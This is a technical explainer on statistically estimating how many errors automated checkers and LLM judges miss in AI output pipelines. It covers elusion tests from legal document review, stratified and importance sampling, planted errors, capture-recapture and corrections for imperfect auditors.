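A margin of half a percentage point may also be too wide for estimating the false-negative rate. A residual error rate between 0.5% and 1.5% means between 45 and 134 missed errors. If the checker caught 600 errors, its false-negative rate is between 7% and 18%. If it caught 50, the rate is between 47% and 73%.

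Another approach is to label one random sample drawn from all outputs. The estimated false-negative rate is then the share of bad outputs in the sample that passed, with no scaling. Dimm calculates that a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 400 bad outputs. Finding that many means labelling about 4,000 outputs if 10% are bad, and 40,000 if 1% are.

If the operator only needs to decide whether a checker is good enough, the audit can often stop sooner. Dimm designed a staged test for this. To decide whether a false-negative rate is above or below 25%, auditors label random outputs until they have found 25 bad ones. They approve the checker if it caught at least 24 of these and reject it if it caught 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue to 50, 100, 200 and, if necessary, 400 bad outputs, with a new pair of limits at each stage.

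The limits account for the repeated testing. The chance of approving a checker with a false-negative rate above 30% is at most 2.5%, as is the chance of rejecting one with a rate below 20%. On average, the test needs about 50 bad outputs if the true rate is 10% and about 270 if it is 25%.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have years of experience with audits like these. In American civil cases, each side must give the other the documents relevant to its requests, which lawyers call *responsive*. Large cases involve millions of documents, so a keyword search or trained classifier selects the ones people will read. The documents it leaves out form the *null set*.

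An *elusion test* estimates how many responsive documents the null set contains. Lawyers review a random sample of the null set and calculate the share that is responsive, called *elusion*. Elusion corresponds to the residual error rate of a release pipeline.

Courts have accepted the test as a reasonable check on a search. In a case about the price of the drug Acthar, the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of about 2,400 documents from the null set of a keyword search, enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The defendant said this would be expensive but offered no evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), found the test reasonable and proportionate to the case.

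A low elusion rate is easy to misread. The law firm Sidley describes a 2023 patent dispute in which one side sampled 2,397 documents and found two responsive ones, or 0.08%. In a null set of about 660,000 documents, that rate implies about 530 missed documents. A later keyword search found 28 responsive documents, none of which had been in the sample. The court-appointed special master overseeing the dispute thought this cast doubt on the test.

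Statistically, it was weak evidence against the test. A sample of that size had only about a 10% chance of including any of those 28 documents, and the result already implied that many more remained. The sample was so small that the exact interval for the number of missed documents runs from about 70 to 2,000.

An elusion test can also make recall look too high if lawyers use it alone. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents. A classifier chose one million for people to read, and they marked a quarter of these as responsive. Experts then reviewed a sample from each of the three groups:

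| | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read and marked responsive** | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| **Read and marked not responsive** | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| **Never read** | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last sample and assumes that the human readers made no mistakes. The resulting recall is 250,000/330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. The share of responsive documents missed is therefore 63% instead of 24%, mostly because the readers wrongly set aside 300,000 of them.

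Treating every rejection as a caught error would lower the estimated false-negative rate in the running example from 40% to 28%, because 450 of the 1,050 rejections are false alarms. If a person in the release pipeline can review and release outputs that the checker rejected, some bad outputs will reach users that way. An audit of the whole pipeline therefore needs a separate sample of the outputs released after review.

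The difference can be large in real cases. ACEDS cites a 2024 study in which, in five instances, estimates from elusion tests were 16 to 36 percentage points higher than estimates from all three groups. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion test gave a recall of 100%, but a blind expert review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64%. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and may have picked striking cases, but the arithmetic behind the criticism is sound.

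A widely copied order from an antitrust case about broiler chickens avoids the problem. *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) required samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from the three groups. An expert reviewed them in one shuffled set, without knowing each document's group or how it had been marked before. In April 2025, a court in an insulin pricing case rejected a plan to use an elusion test alone and ordered this design instead.

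Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but is not decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or only repeat what other documents contain. An operator could likewise report how serious the missed errors were, since ten wrong dosages matter more than ten misspelt names.

Lawyers still use the same approach. The *Joint Progress Report* (2026) from an antitrust case about health insurance payments contains a protocol with samples of 400, 400 and 1,200 documents. If recall is below 70%, the party must review more documents and repeat the sampling. A recall of 70% means a false-negative rate of 30%, so this standard may be too lax for software that releases code or medical advice.

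### When audited outputs are related

The formulas above treat the labels as independent. Labels on related outputs can provide less information than independent ones, because an error in one output makes errors in the others more likely.

In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model turns a competition mathematics problem into a small program, which generates new versions of the problem with their answers. Experts checked 209 new versions and found no errors. If each version is counted separately, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But the 209 versions came from only 149 programs, and a mistake in a program could affect every version it produced. Counting each program once raises the limit to 2.0%.

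The second figure is more conservative. It would be correct if all versions from one program were always right or wrong together, but the correct figure is probably between the two.

The choice of unit matters even more in small audits. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions in a test on 20 physical components. With 20 units, the upper limit on the false admission rate is 13.9%. Counting each combination of component and operating regime as a unit gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive.

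In a release pipeline, related outputs might be several answers to one user, several changes to one file, or many reports from one template. The auditor can ignore these relations if they draw individual outputs at random from a fixed pool and want to know only about that pool. The relations matter if the auditor samples whole groups, such as complete conversations, or wants to predict the error rate of future outputs.

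When outputs come in groups of *g* and errors within a group have correlation *r*, the usual adjustment is to divide the number of labels by 1 + (*g* − 1)*r*. If the 400 passes in the example came from 100 conversations with four outputs each, and *r* was 0.3, they would be equivalent to only about 210 independent labels. The interval for the false-negative rate would widen from ±11 points to about ±15. Sampling one output from each of 400 conversations avoids most of this loss of precision.

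### When to repeat the audit

How much work it takes to bring an audit up to date depends on what has changed in the pipeline.

Changing the generator or its prompt requires new labels, because the old labels are for outputs the pipeline no longer produces. The earlier comparisons of generators suggest that the false-negative rate may rise even if a new generator makes fewer errors, since errors from stronger models are often harder to notice.

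If only the checker, its prompt or its threshold has changed, the operator can often reuse the old labels. The new checker judges the same 600 outputs, and each keeps the weight of its original pool. A sampled pass stands for about 22.4 outputs and a sampled rejection for 5.25. Suppose the new checker catches 9 of the 18 errors that the old checker missed and 100 of the 114 that the old checker caught. It then misses an estimated 9 × 22.4 + 14 × 5.25, or about 275 errors out of 1,001, a false-negative rate of 27%.

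This works only if the new checker does not change the outputs, as it would if the generator revised its drafts in response to the checker's comments. The operator also must not have used the same labels to choose the new prompt or threshold. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees require the filter, or the list of candidate filters, to be fixed before anyone looks at the audit labels. Someone who tries 20 prompts on 600 labelled outputs and keeps the best one needs fresh labels to find out how good it is.

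Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that a checker's context can make it more lenient, so it is also worth at least rerunning the checker on the outputs already labeled when the way that context is assembled changes. They also record the exact revision of each model they tested. An operator who does the same can tell when a provider has replaced a model under the same name.

The overall miss rate can change with the mix of tasks, even if the models stay the same. Suppose a checker misses 20% of errors in code and 70% of errors in written reports. If each kind of task produces half of the errors, the overall rate is 45%. If reports produce 80% of the errors, the overall rate is 60%. An operator who records the type of each task in the audit can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix, but can't use the audit to estimate the rate for a type of task it didn't include.

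Cheng and colleagues' system shows how much a new type of task can matter. When it changed only the numbers and wording of a problem, experts found no errors in the versions that had passed the automatic checks. When it made problems harder by changing the calculation, experts initially rejected 566 of 2,299. The checks were also weaker in the second case, because a problem with a changed calculation has no known answer to compare against.

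The audit is worth repeating from time to time even if nothing is known to have changed, and a sudden shift in the share of outputs the checker rejects is a good reason to repeat it early. A small audit will miss some moderate changes. If the residual error rate doubled from 4.5% to 9%, two audits of 400 passed outputs each would have only about a 70% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

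## Getting more from few expert labels

A random audit uses most of its labels on good outputs. In the running example, 382 of the 400 passed outputs that the experts read were good, and the whole estimate of missed errors depends on the other 18. Finding 100 missed errors this way would take about 2,200 labels, or 10,000 if only 1% of passed outputs were bad.

Auditors have three main ways to get by with fewer expert labels. They can sample suspicious outputs more heavily and correct the estimate for the oversampling, plant errors and count how many the checker detects, or compare which errors two checkers detect. The first method gives the right answer on average even if auditors guess poorly about which outputs are suspicious. The other two rely on assumptions about which errors checkers detect, and if those assumptions are wrong, collecting more data doesn't correct the estimate.

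### Sampling suspicious outputs more heavily

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the passed outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The groups can come from anything the pipeline records for every output, such as the checker's confidence, the type of task or the length of the text. The estimated number of missed errors is

$$\hat M = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

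where *N<sub>h</sub>* is the number of outputs in stratum *h*, *n<sub>h</sub>* the number labelled and *x<sub>h</sub>* the number of those that are bad. This is the scaling step of the basic audit, applied within the passed pool.

If *p<sub>h</sub>* is the share of stratum *h* that is bad and *N* is the size of the whole pool, the standard error of the estimated share of bad outputs is approximately

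$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

For a fixed total of *n* labels, *Neyman allocation* makes this as small as possible:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sum_k N_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its outputs are a fairly even mix of good and bad.

Suppose the checker reports its confidence, and 950 of the 8,950 passes have low confidence. The gain from 400 labels depends on how many of the 400 missed errors are in that group:

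| How the auditor divides 400 labels | Standard error if the group holds 190 missed errors | Standard error if it holds 360 |
|---|---|---|
| No strata | 1.03 points | 1.03 points |
| 200 to each group | 1.05 points | 0.58 points |
| In proportion to size | 1.00 points | 0.86 points |
| Neyman allocation | 0.93 points | 0.57 points |

If the low-confidence group holds 190 missed errors, 20% of its outputs are bad, compared with 2.6% of the rest. Even with that difference, the best division of labels, 92 to the low-confidence group and 308 to the others, reduces the standard error only from 1.03 to 0.93 points and the margin on the false-negative rate from about ±11 points to ±10. If the group holds 360 missed errors, the standard error falls to 0.57 points and the margin to about ±7. A simple random sample would need about 1,300 labels to match that.

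The limit comes from errors that the checker passes with high confidence. In the weaker case, 210 such errors are scattered among 8,000 confident passes, and the auditor can only search those at random. Even if the auditor already knew every bad output in the low-confidence group and spent all 400 labels on the other 8,000, the standard error would still be 0.71 points. A shared blind spot is likely to produce such misses, because an error the checker doesn't detect won't lower its confidence.

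Skipping the confident passes because they yield so few errors per label makes the estimated false-negative rate too low. An auditor who put all 400 labels into the low-confidence group would estimate about 190 missed errors and a false-negative rate of 24%, when the true rate is 40%. The auditor could not detect the other 210 missed errors from those labels. Putting only 20 labels on the confident passes is not much better, because there is a 59% chance of finding no errors, and a single bad output would add 400 to the estimated number of missed errors.

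Neyman allocation also requires the error rates that the audit is meant to estimate. An auditor can take rough values from an earlier audit or a small pilot, or divide the labels in proportion to group size. In their simulated audits of exam answers, Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with proportional numbers and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true error rates. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so dividing the labels equally was worse than not stratifying at all, because it put too many labels on confidence levels that the model rarely reported.

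This works even if the stated confidence is inaccurate. On a related set of questions with images, all eight models tested were overconfident, one by nearly 60 points. The estimates stay right on average because confidence only determines which group an answer belongs to, and each group's error rate comes from the labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how many human ratings stratification saves when a model has already rated every item. The best plan assigns more human ratings to the kinds of item where the model's ratings are poor predictors of human ratings. This plan saved up to 12.9% of the human ratings when the model's ratings explained 80% of the variation in human ratings for one kind of item and 10% for another, but barely 2% when those figures were 60% and 30%.

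### Giving each output its own chance of selection

*Importance sampling* dispenses with groups and gives each output its own chance of selection, *π<sub>i</sub>*, which is higher if the output looks more suspicious. Each bad output found then counts as 1/*π<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\hat M = \sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one. The estimate is right on average as long as every output has some chance of selection, but it can vary widely. If an output had a one-in-1,000 chance of selection and the expert labels it bad, it adds 1,000 to the estimate, more than twice the true total. One safeguard is to draw 200 of the 400 labels uniformly, so that no bad output can add more than about 45 to the estimate.

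*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods by dividing outputs into strata and sampling suspicious outputs more often within each. Its tests covered six datasets and used conventional classifiers, not language models. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, the combined method with 100 labels was about as precise as random sampling with 900.

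The other gains were smaller. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the classifier's scores predicted its errors poorly. Adding strata made 50 labels as useful as about 80. On a different digit dataset, however, importance sampling worked better without strata. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination can fail to help if the scores are misleading enough. A language model checker with a blind spot could easily have misleading scores, so the ninefold gain is probably not typical for release pipelines.

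### Auditing passes or rejections

The same reasoning applies to dividing labels between passed and rejected outputs. Labeling rejected outputs turns up more bad ones, since more than half are bad in the running example, but it mostly measures false alarms.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives an example from labour economics. A language model with 7 billion parameters labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. The model would have passed the usual check, which is to read some of the advertisements labelled remote, because almost all of those were remote. But it had missed 55% of the remote jobs. These misses made up only about 8% of the advertisements it had not labelled remote, and in the largest stratum of Farahat's audit, each advertisement read represented 300.

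The model tended to catch advertisements for remote jobs that mentioned remote work at the top of a short text and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. Long advertisements were for better-paid jobs, so the model's labels understated the pay advantage of remote work by nearly 40%. A checker that overlooks details in long outputs could similarly miss errors in the most elaborate reports or code changes, where errors may also do the most harm.

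In the running example, the best division of 600 labels is about 505 to passes and 95 to rejections. Compared with the original 400 and 200, this lowers the standard error of the false-negative rate from 5.7 points to 5.4. The gain is small because the original division already gave most of the labels to passes.

### A stratified audit that still found too few errors

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to find enough errors. The team built four scanners, each a language model instructed to read records of AI agents taking tests and flag one kind of flaw in those tests. For example, one scanner looked for tests that leaked the answer, and another looked for tools that didn't work.

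One study's target was about 100 confirmed flaws, to measure how often a scanner missed them. With 100, a measured false-negative rate of 15% would have an upper confidence limit of about 22%. If one transcript in ten had the flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts to find that many. The plan was instead to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark, and the results were weighted to correct for the uneven sampling.

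Reviewers read 742 transcripts and confirmed fewer than 100 cases for each scanner: 62 of leaked answers, 20 of ambiguous answer formats, 19 of questions open to guessing and 10 of broken tools.

The weights made a large difference. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the scanner for ambiguous formats caught 14 of the 20 confirmed cases, a raw false-negative rate of 30%. The weighted rate was 75% (interval 49% to 87%) because the six misses came from groups where each transcript stood for many others. The scanner for broken tools caught nine of ten, but its weighted false-negative rate was 26% (interval 0% to 58%). That interval is too wide to tell an operator whether the scanner misses almost nothing or more than half.

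The true rates may be even higher. Reviewers could see the scanners' output while they labelled the test transcripts, so a scanner's failure to flag a flaw may sometimes have led them to miss it too.

### Planted errors

Mohl and colleagues also planted flaws in some transcripts to help develop their scanners, but left those transcripts out of the performance figures. Other researchers use planted errors to measure performance, which requires few expert labels because whoever plants an error already knows that the output is bad.

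Suppose an operator plants 50 errors among ordinary outputs and the checker catches 40. If it also catches 80% of natural errors, the 600 natural errors it caught are 80% of the total. In general, with *K* planted errors, *k* of them caught, and *C* natural errors caught, the estimated number of missed natural errors is

$$\hat M = C\,\frac{K-k}{k}$$

This gives 600 × 10/40 = 150 missed errors and a false-negative rate of 20%. In the running example, the true numbers are 400 and 40%. The estimate is too low because the planted errors were easier to notice than the natural ones. If they had been harder to notice and the checker had caught only 20 of the 50, the estimate would have been 900 missed errors and a rate of 60%.

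The usual confidence interval does not correct for this. For 10 misses out of 50 planted errors, it runs from 10% to 34%, which excludes the true rate. For 100 misses out of 500, it would narrow to between 17% and 24% and still exclude the true rate.

Planting errors is most attractive when natural ones are too rare to study. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, had almost no natural examples of a conceptual error behind a correct answer, so it planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. Half the defects changed a single digit, and half misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. Each model judge saw the altered step and, separately, the original. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step alone, which prevents a judge that flags everything from getting a perfect score. The four judges flagged at most about a third of the conceptual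 defects.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

OpenAI made an early comparison of inserted and natural bugs in its work on CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI required the contractors to confirm that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The inserted bugs were more severe than a set of natural bugs, and human reviewers found them harder to catch.

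This doesn't show that natural bugs are generally easier to catch, because the natural set contained only bugs that a person had already noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs have quite a different distribution from natural ones. CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. If a team trains or tunes a checker on planted errors and then tests it on similar ones, the checker's score could therefore improve while it gets worse at catching other errors.

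In the cleanest recent comparison, however, reviewers missed real bugs more often than synthetic ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It used 42 circuit designs, each with a correct version, one with a real bug written by a language model, and one with a synthetic bug made by changing a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both parts of the experiment, so a difference in strictness doesn't explain the gap.

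If a checker with these rates caught 600 real bugs, an estimate based on the synthetic bugs would be that it missed about 11, but it would actually have missed about 35. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out as a single oddity, while a model's own bug is part of code written to look right. The real bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model family, and the gap could be larger for errors by current models, which tend to be more coherent.

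The gap is wider for scientific papers, but the comparison is less clean. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert contradictions into AI conference papers. Their review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claim. They then tested the system on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of a real error. It raised a similar problem in 26% of these papers and the exact problem in 16%.

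Part of this gap comes from differences in the papers. The withdrawn ones were mostly in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers. Contradictions of a main claim are also the easiest kind to catch, and the system caught fewer contradictions in minor details. But some of the planted contradictions were probably conspicuous in themselves, since people who read 50 of them found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences.

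The types of error planted can affect the measured catch rate as much as the choice of checker does. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real astrophysics and machine learning papers. In one setup, GPT-5.5's catch rate ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the type of error. An operator could move the overall rate almost anywhere between those figures by planting more of one type. The mix of errors that a pipeline naturally makes is hard to copy, because its records show only the types that the checker catches.

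Making planted errors look realistic does not solve this problem. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of model-written faulty programs for the work of real students, but the model's bugs were much less varied. Faulty conditions and mistakes at the boundary of a range made up 68% of them, while 28% of the students' programs had errors that fit none of the standard categories.

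The best errors to plant are probably natural ones found by a random audit, including those the checker passed, because errors taken from rejections or complaints are ones somebody has already noticed. Planted errors are useful for monitoring even if they are unrepresentative. If a checker that used to catch 40 of the same 50 planted errors now catches 25, something has changed, and a new audit may be needed.

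### Overlap between two checkers

The earlier calculation with two independent checkers is an example of *capture-recapture*, which estimates the number of unseen errors from the overlap between their catches. If one checker catches *n*<sub>1</sub> bad outputs, the other catches *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m*<sub>12</sub> are common to both, the estimated total is

$$\hat B = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m_{12}}$$

This assumes that the second checker is equally likely to catch a bad output whether or not the first one caught it. Suppose each checker catches 600 of the 1,000 bad outputs in the running example, and 450 of these are caught by both. The estimated total is 600 × 600/450, or 800. Together the checkers caught 750, so the method implies that both missed only 50 bad outputs, when they missed 250. It therefore estimates each checker's false-negative rate as 25% instead of 40%.

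The estimate is too low because both checkers tend to catch the same errors. It can be too high if the checkers look for different things. If one focuses on calculations and the other on citations, they might catch only 300 of the same errors, and the estimate would be 1,200.

Both kinds of dependence occur. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so an estimate from two model checkers will usually be too low. But *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human reviewers and AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs of the same scientific papers. An estimate from one human and one model could therefore be too high. When both effects are present, the operator may not know which is larger.

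Software engineers have tried using capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after people have inspected a document, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. Having more checkers makes it possible to model some of the dependence between them, but the data still don't include errors that all of them miss.

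A common refinement, the Chapman formula, corrects for small counts:

$$\hat B = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m_{12}+1} - 1$$

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied capture-recapture to two automatic classifiers that searched 2,000 prediction markets for a particular kind. One flagged 49 markets and the other flagged 56, and 30 markets were on both lists. This gives an estimate of 91 markets of that kind in total, with an interval from 78 to 104. The paper notes that dependence between the classifiers would make the estimate too low, and uses it only as a diagnostic.

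The Chapman formula can also produce an estimate that the data don't support. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with language models, describes a case where one reviewer found no defects and another found 12. The formula gives a total of 12 because it always returns the other reviewer's count when one finds nothing. This total is not evidence that no defects remain, because a reviewer who finds nothing provides no information about how many the other missed.

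Another approach is to extrapolate from the rate at which people find errors. *PROBE* (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed in 20 software projects after a given date. From the pace of these fixes, it estimates that people would fix 5,200 to 5,900 such bugs within five years of that date and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. This method doesn't need independent checkers, but it assumes that the pace will keep following the same curve. The estimate also excludes bugs that nobody would ever find and fix.

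Capture-recapture may not save labels, since experts have to check whether each flagged output is actually bad. If each checker independently rejects 5% of the 9,000 good outputs, the two together flag about 1,630 outputs, 750 bad and 880 good. Checking them all would take more than twice as many labels as the random audit of 600.

A second checker can be more useful for guiding which outputs experts label. In the example, it would flag about 580 of the 8,950 outputs that the first checker passed, and 150 of those 580 would be bad. An auditor can treat the 580 and the rest of the 8,950 as two strata and divide 400 expert labels between them. With the best division, the standard error is 0.94 points instead of 1.03. The gain is modest, but the estimate is right on average even if both checkers miss the same bad outputs, because experts also label a random sample of the outputs that both passed.

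## When the auditor also makes mistakes

The audits described so far count an output as bad if the expert says it is. But experts overlook errors and sometimes mark good outputs as bad, and a model judge used in their place usually does both more often. Labelling a larger sample doesn't correct these mistakes.

### What the auditor's mistakes do to the rate

In the running example, an expert who labels 400 passed outputs should find about 18 bad ones. An expert who overlooks half of these finds 9, which scales up to about 201 errors missed by the checker instead of 403. If the same expert recognises every error that the checker caught, the estimated false-negative rate is 201/(201 + 599), or 25%, instead of the true 40%.

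If the auditor overlooks half of the errors in each pool, the estimate stays the same. The audit then counts about 201 errors that the checker missed and 300 that it caught, so the rate is still 40%. The estimate is too low only if the auditor overlooks a larger share of the errors that the checker missed than of those it caught. This is likely, because errors that got past one check are probably harder to notice.

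An auditor who marks good outputs as bad usually inflates the estimated miss rate. If the auditor wrongly marks 2% of the 8,550 good passed outputs as bad, that adds about 171 false misses. The same error rate among the good outputs the checker rejected adds only 9 false catches, so the estimated miss rate rises to 48%. The overestimate is larger when bad outputs are rare. If only 1% of outputs were bad and the checker's error rates stayed the same, this auditor would report a miss rate of about 77%.

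An auditor who makes both kinds of mistake can still get close to the true miss rate by luck. If the auditor overlooks half of the 400 missed errors and wrongly flags 2% of the good outputs that passed, the audit finds 371 apparent misses, or 4.15% of the pool, close to the true 4.5%. But 171 of those 371 outputs are good, so anyone who used them to improve the checker would be training it partly on false alarms.

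### Disagreement, blinding and adjudication

Experts can disagree a lot about what is good enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Judging a paper depends more on taste than checking a calculation does, so auditors of most pipelines should agree more often. But auditors who agree can still be wrong, because they may have overlooked the same error.

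The arithmetic above also shows how much it matters to hide the checker's verdict from the experts. Suppose that when they work blind, they recognise 75% of the errors in each pool, but when they can see the verdicts, they recognise 60% of the errors the checker passed and 90% of those it caught. The blind audit then gives a miss rate of 40%, and the unblinded audit gives 31%.

Having several experts label each output helps only if you combine their labels with the right rule. Suppose three experts each overlook half of the errors the pipeline missed and wrongly flag 2% of good outputs, and that they make these mistakes independently. Their majority vote wrongly flags only about 0.1% of good outputs, but it still overlooks half of the errors. If any one expert's objection instead sends an output to an adjudicator, the adjudicator receives about 16 of the 18 errors in the sample, along with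 about 22 good outputs. The adjudicator then reads 38 outputs instead of 400, each with a specific objection to confirm or dismiss. Real experts overlook some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller.

Pinterest uses both majority votes and adjudication to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A model labels a random sample every day. Before launch, the model's results must agree closely enough with the majority vote of three human labels per item. When the measured rate jumps, the model labels the same sample again, and specialists review the flagged items that affect the estimate most.

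Reviewing only the items the first auditor flagged can lower the count of bad outputs but not raise it. That suits Pinterest, where violations are rare and false alarms are the main worry. An operator looking for missed errors also needs a second review of some outputs the first auditor called good.

Reference labels sometimes come largely from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories used to test a judge, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

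### Correcting a model judge's count

A model judge can label all 8,950 passed outputs for less than experts would charge to label a few hundred. Dobi and colleagues put the saving at more than tenfold. The judge's count is wrong in the same two ways as a human auditor's, but we can correct it if we know the judge's error rates.

Let *u* be the true share of the pool that is bad, *t* the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad outputs it flags) and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share *q* that it flags is made up of real errors and false alarms:

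$$q = tu + f(1-u)$$

Solving for *u* gives the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$u = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Like the auditor above, a judge with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2% flags 4.15% of the passed outputs. The correction gives (0.0415 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02), or 4.5%, which is the true share of passed outputs that are bad.

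The correction needs the judge's sensitivity on errors that the checker passed. Suppose the judge recognises all 600 of the errors that the checker caught and half of the 400 it missed. The judge's sensitivity is then 80% across all 1,000 bad outputs. Applying that figure to the passed outputs gives a corrected error share of 2.75%, or about 246 missed errors, so the checker's false-negative rate appears to be 29% when it is actually 40%.

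Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact size of this mistake. If the false-alarm rate is right but the assumed sensitivity is *t′*, the corrected share is off by

$$\frac{u\,(t-t')}{t'-f}$$

which here is 0.0447 × (−0.30)/0.78, or −1.7 percentage points.

A small mistake in the false-alarm rate does similar harm. With the sensitivity correctly set at 50%, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 2% gives an estimated false-negative rate of 49%, and assuming 3% gives 27%. With 400 human labels, the judge's false-alarm rate is known only to within about 1.4 points. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, and in the example it is almost half of that share. They also measure the judge on outputs drawn by the same random design as the main sample, so that its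 error rates apply to the same population.

A judge's accuracy can vary greatly with the length of the run it is judging. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In a simulation of four agents, correcting every agent's success rate with the same average judge error rates gave estimates that were wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. Estimates that used a random human audit of each agent's runs were off by less than 0.3 points on average.

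Measuring the judge separately for each kind of run is slow because it takes many labels. With runs divided into 48 kinds by length, task and tool use, 600 labels gave enough data only for kinds that made up 21% of the runs. With 4,800 labels, that share rose to 80%.

The correction also becomes unstable when *t* − *f* is small, because it divides by that difference. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge had a difference of 0.38 on biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one calibration for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the less accurate model was better. An operator could make the same mistake by calibrating a judge on the old generator's outputs and reusing that calibration to compare the old generator with the new one.

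### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't need the judge's two error rates. It takes the judge's average over the whole pool and adds the average difference between human and judge on a random sample:

$$\hat u = \text{judge's share in the pool} + \left(\text{human share in the sample} - \text{judge's share in the sample}\right)$$

In the example, the judge flags 4.15% of the pool. In the random sample of 400, the experts find 18 bad outputs and the judge flags 17, so the correction adds 0.25 points and the estimate is 4.4%. The corrected estimate is right on average, however poor the judge is, if the human labels are correct. If the experts overlook half of the missed errors, the method corrects the judge towards 2.25%.

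A poor judge can still add noise. A tuned version, called PPI++, therefore starts from the human share and uses only part of the judge's information:

$$\hat u = \text{human share} + \lambda\left(\text{judge's share in the pool} - \text{judge's share in the sample}\right)$$

Setting *λ* to zero ignores the judge. The best value in the example is about 0.52. With the same 400 human labels, the methods compare as follows:

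| Method | Standard error of the share of passed outputs that are bad |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.03 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.80 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.02 points |
| Tuned version | 0.90 points |

The tuned version would narrow the margin on the false-negative rate from about ±11 to ±9.5 points. Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the 4.5% rate of bad outputs observed directly in the sample.

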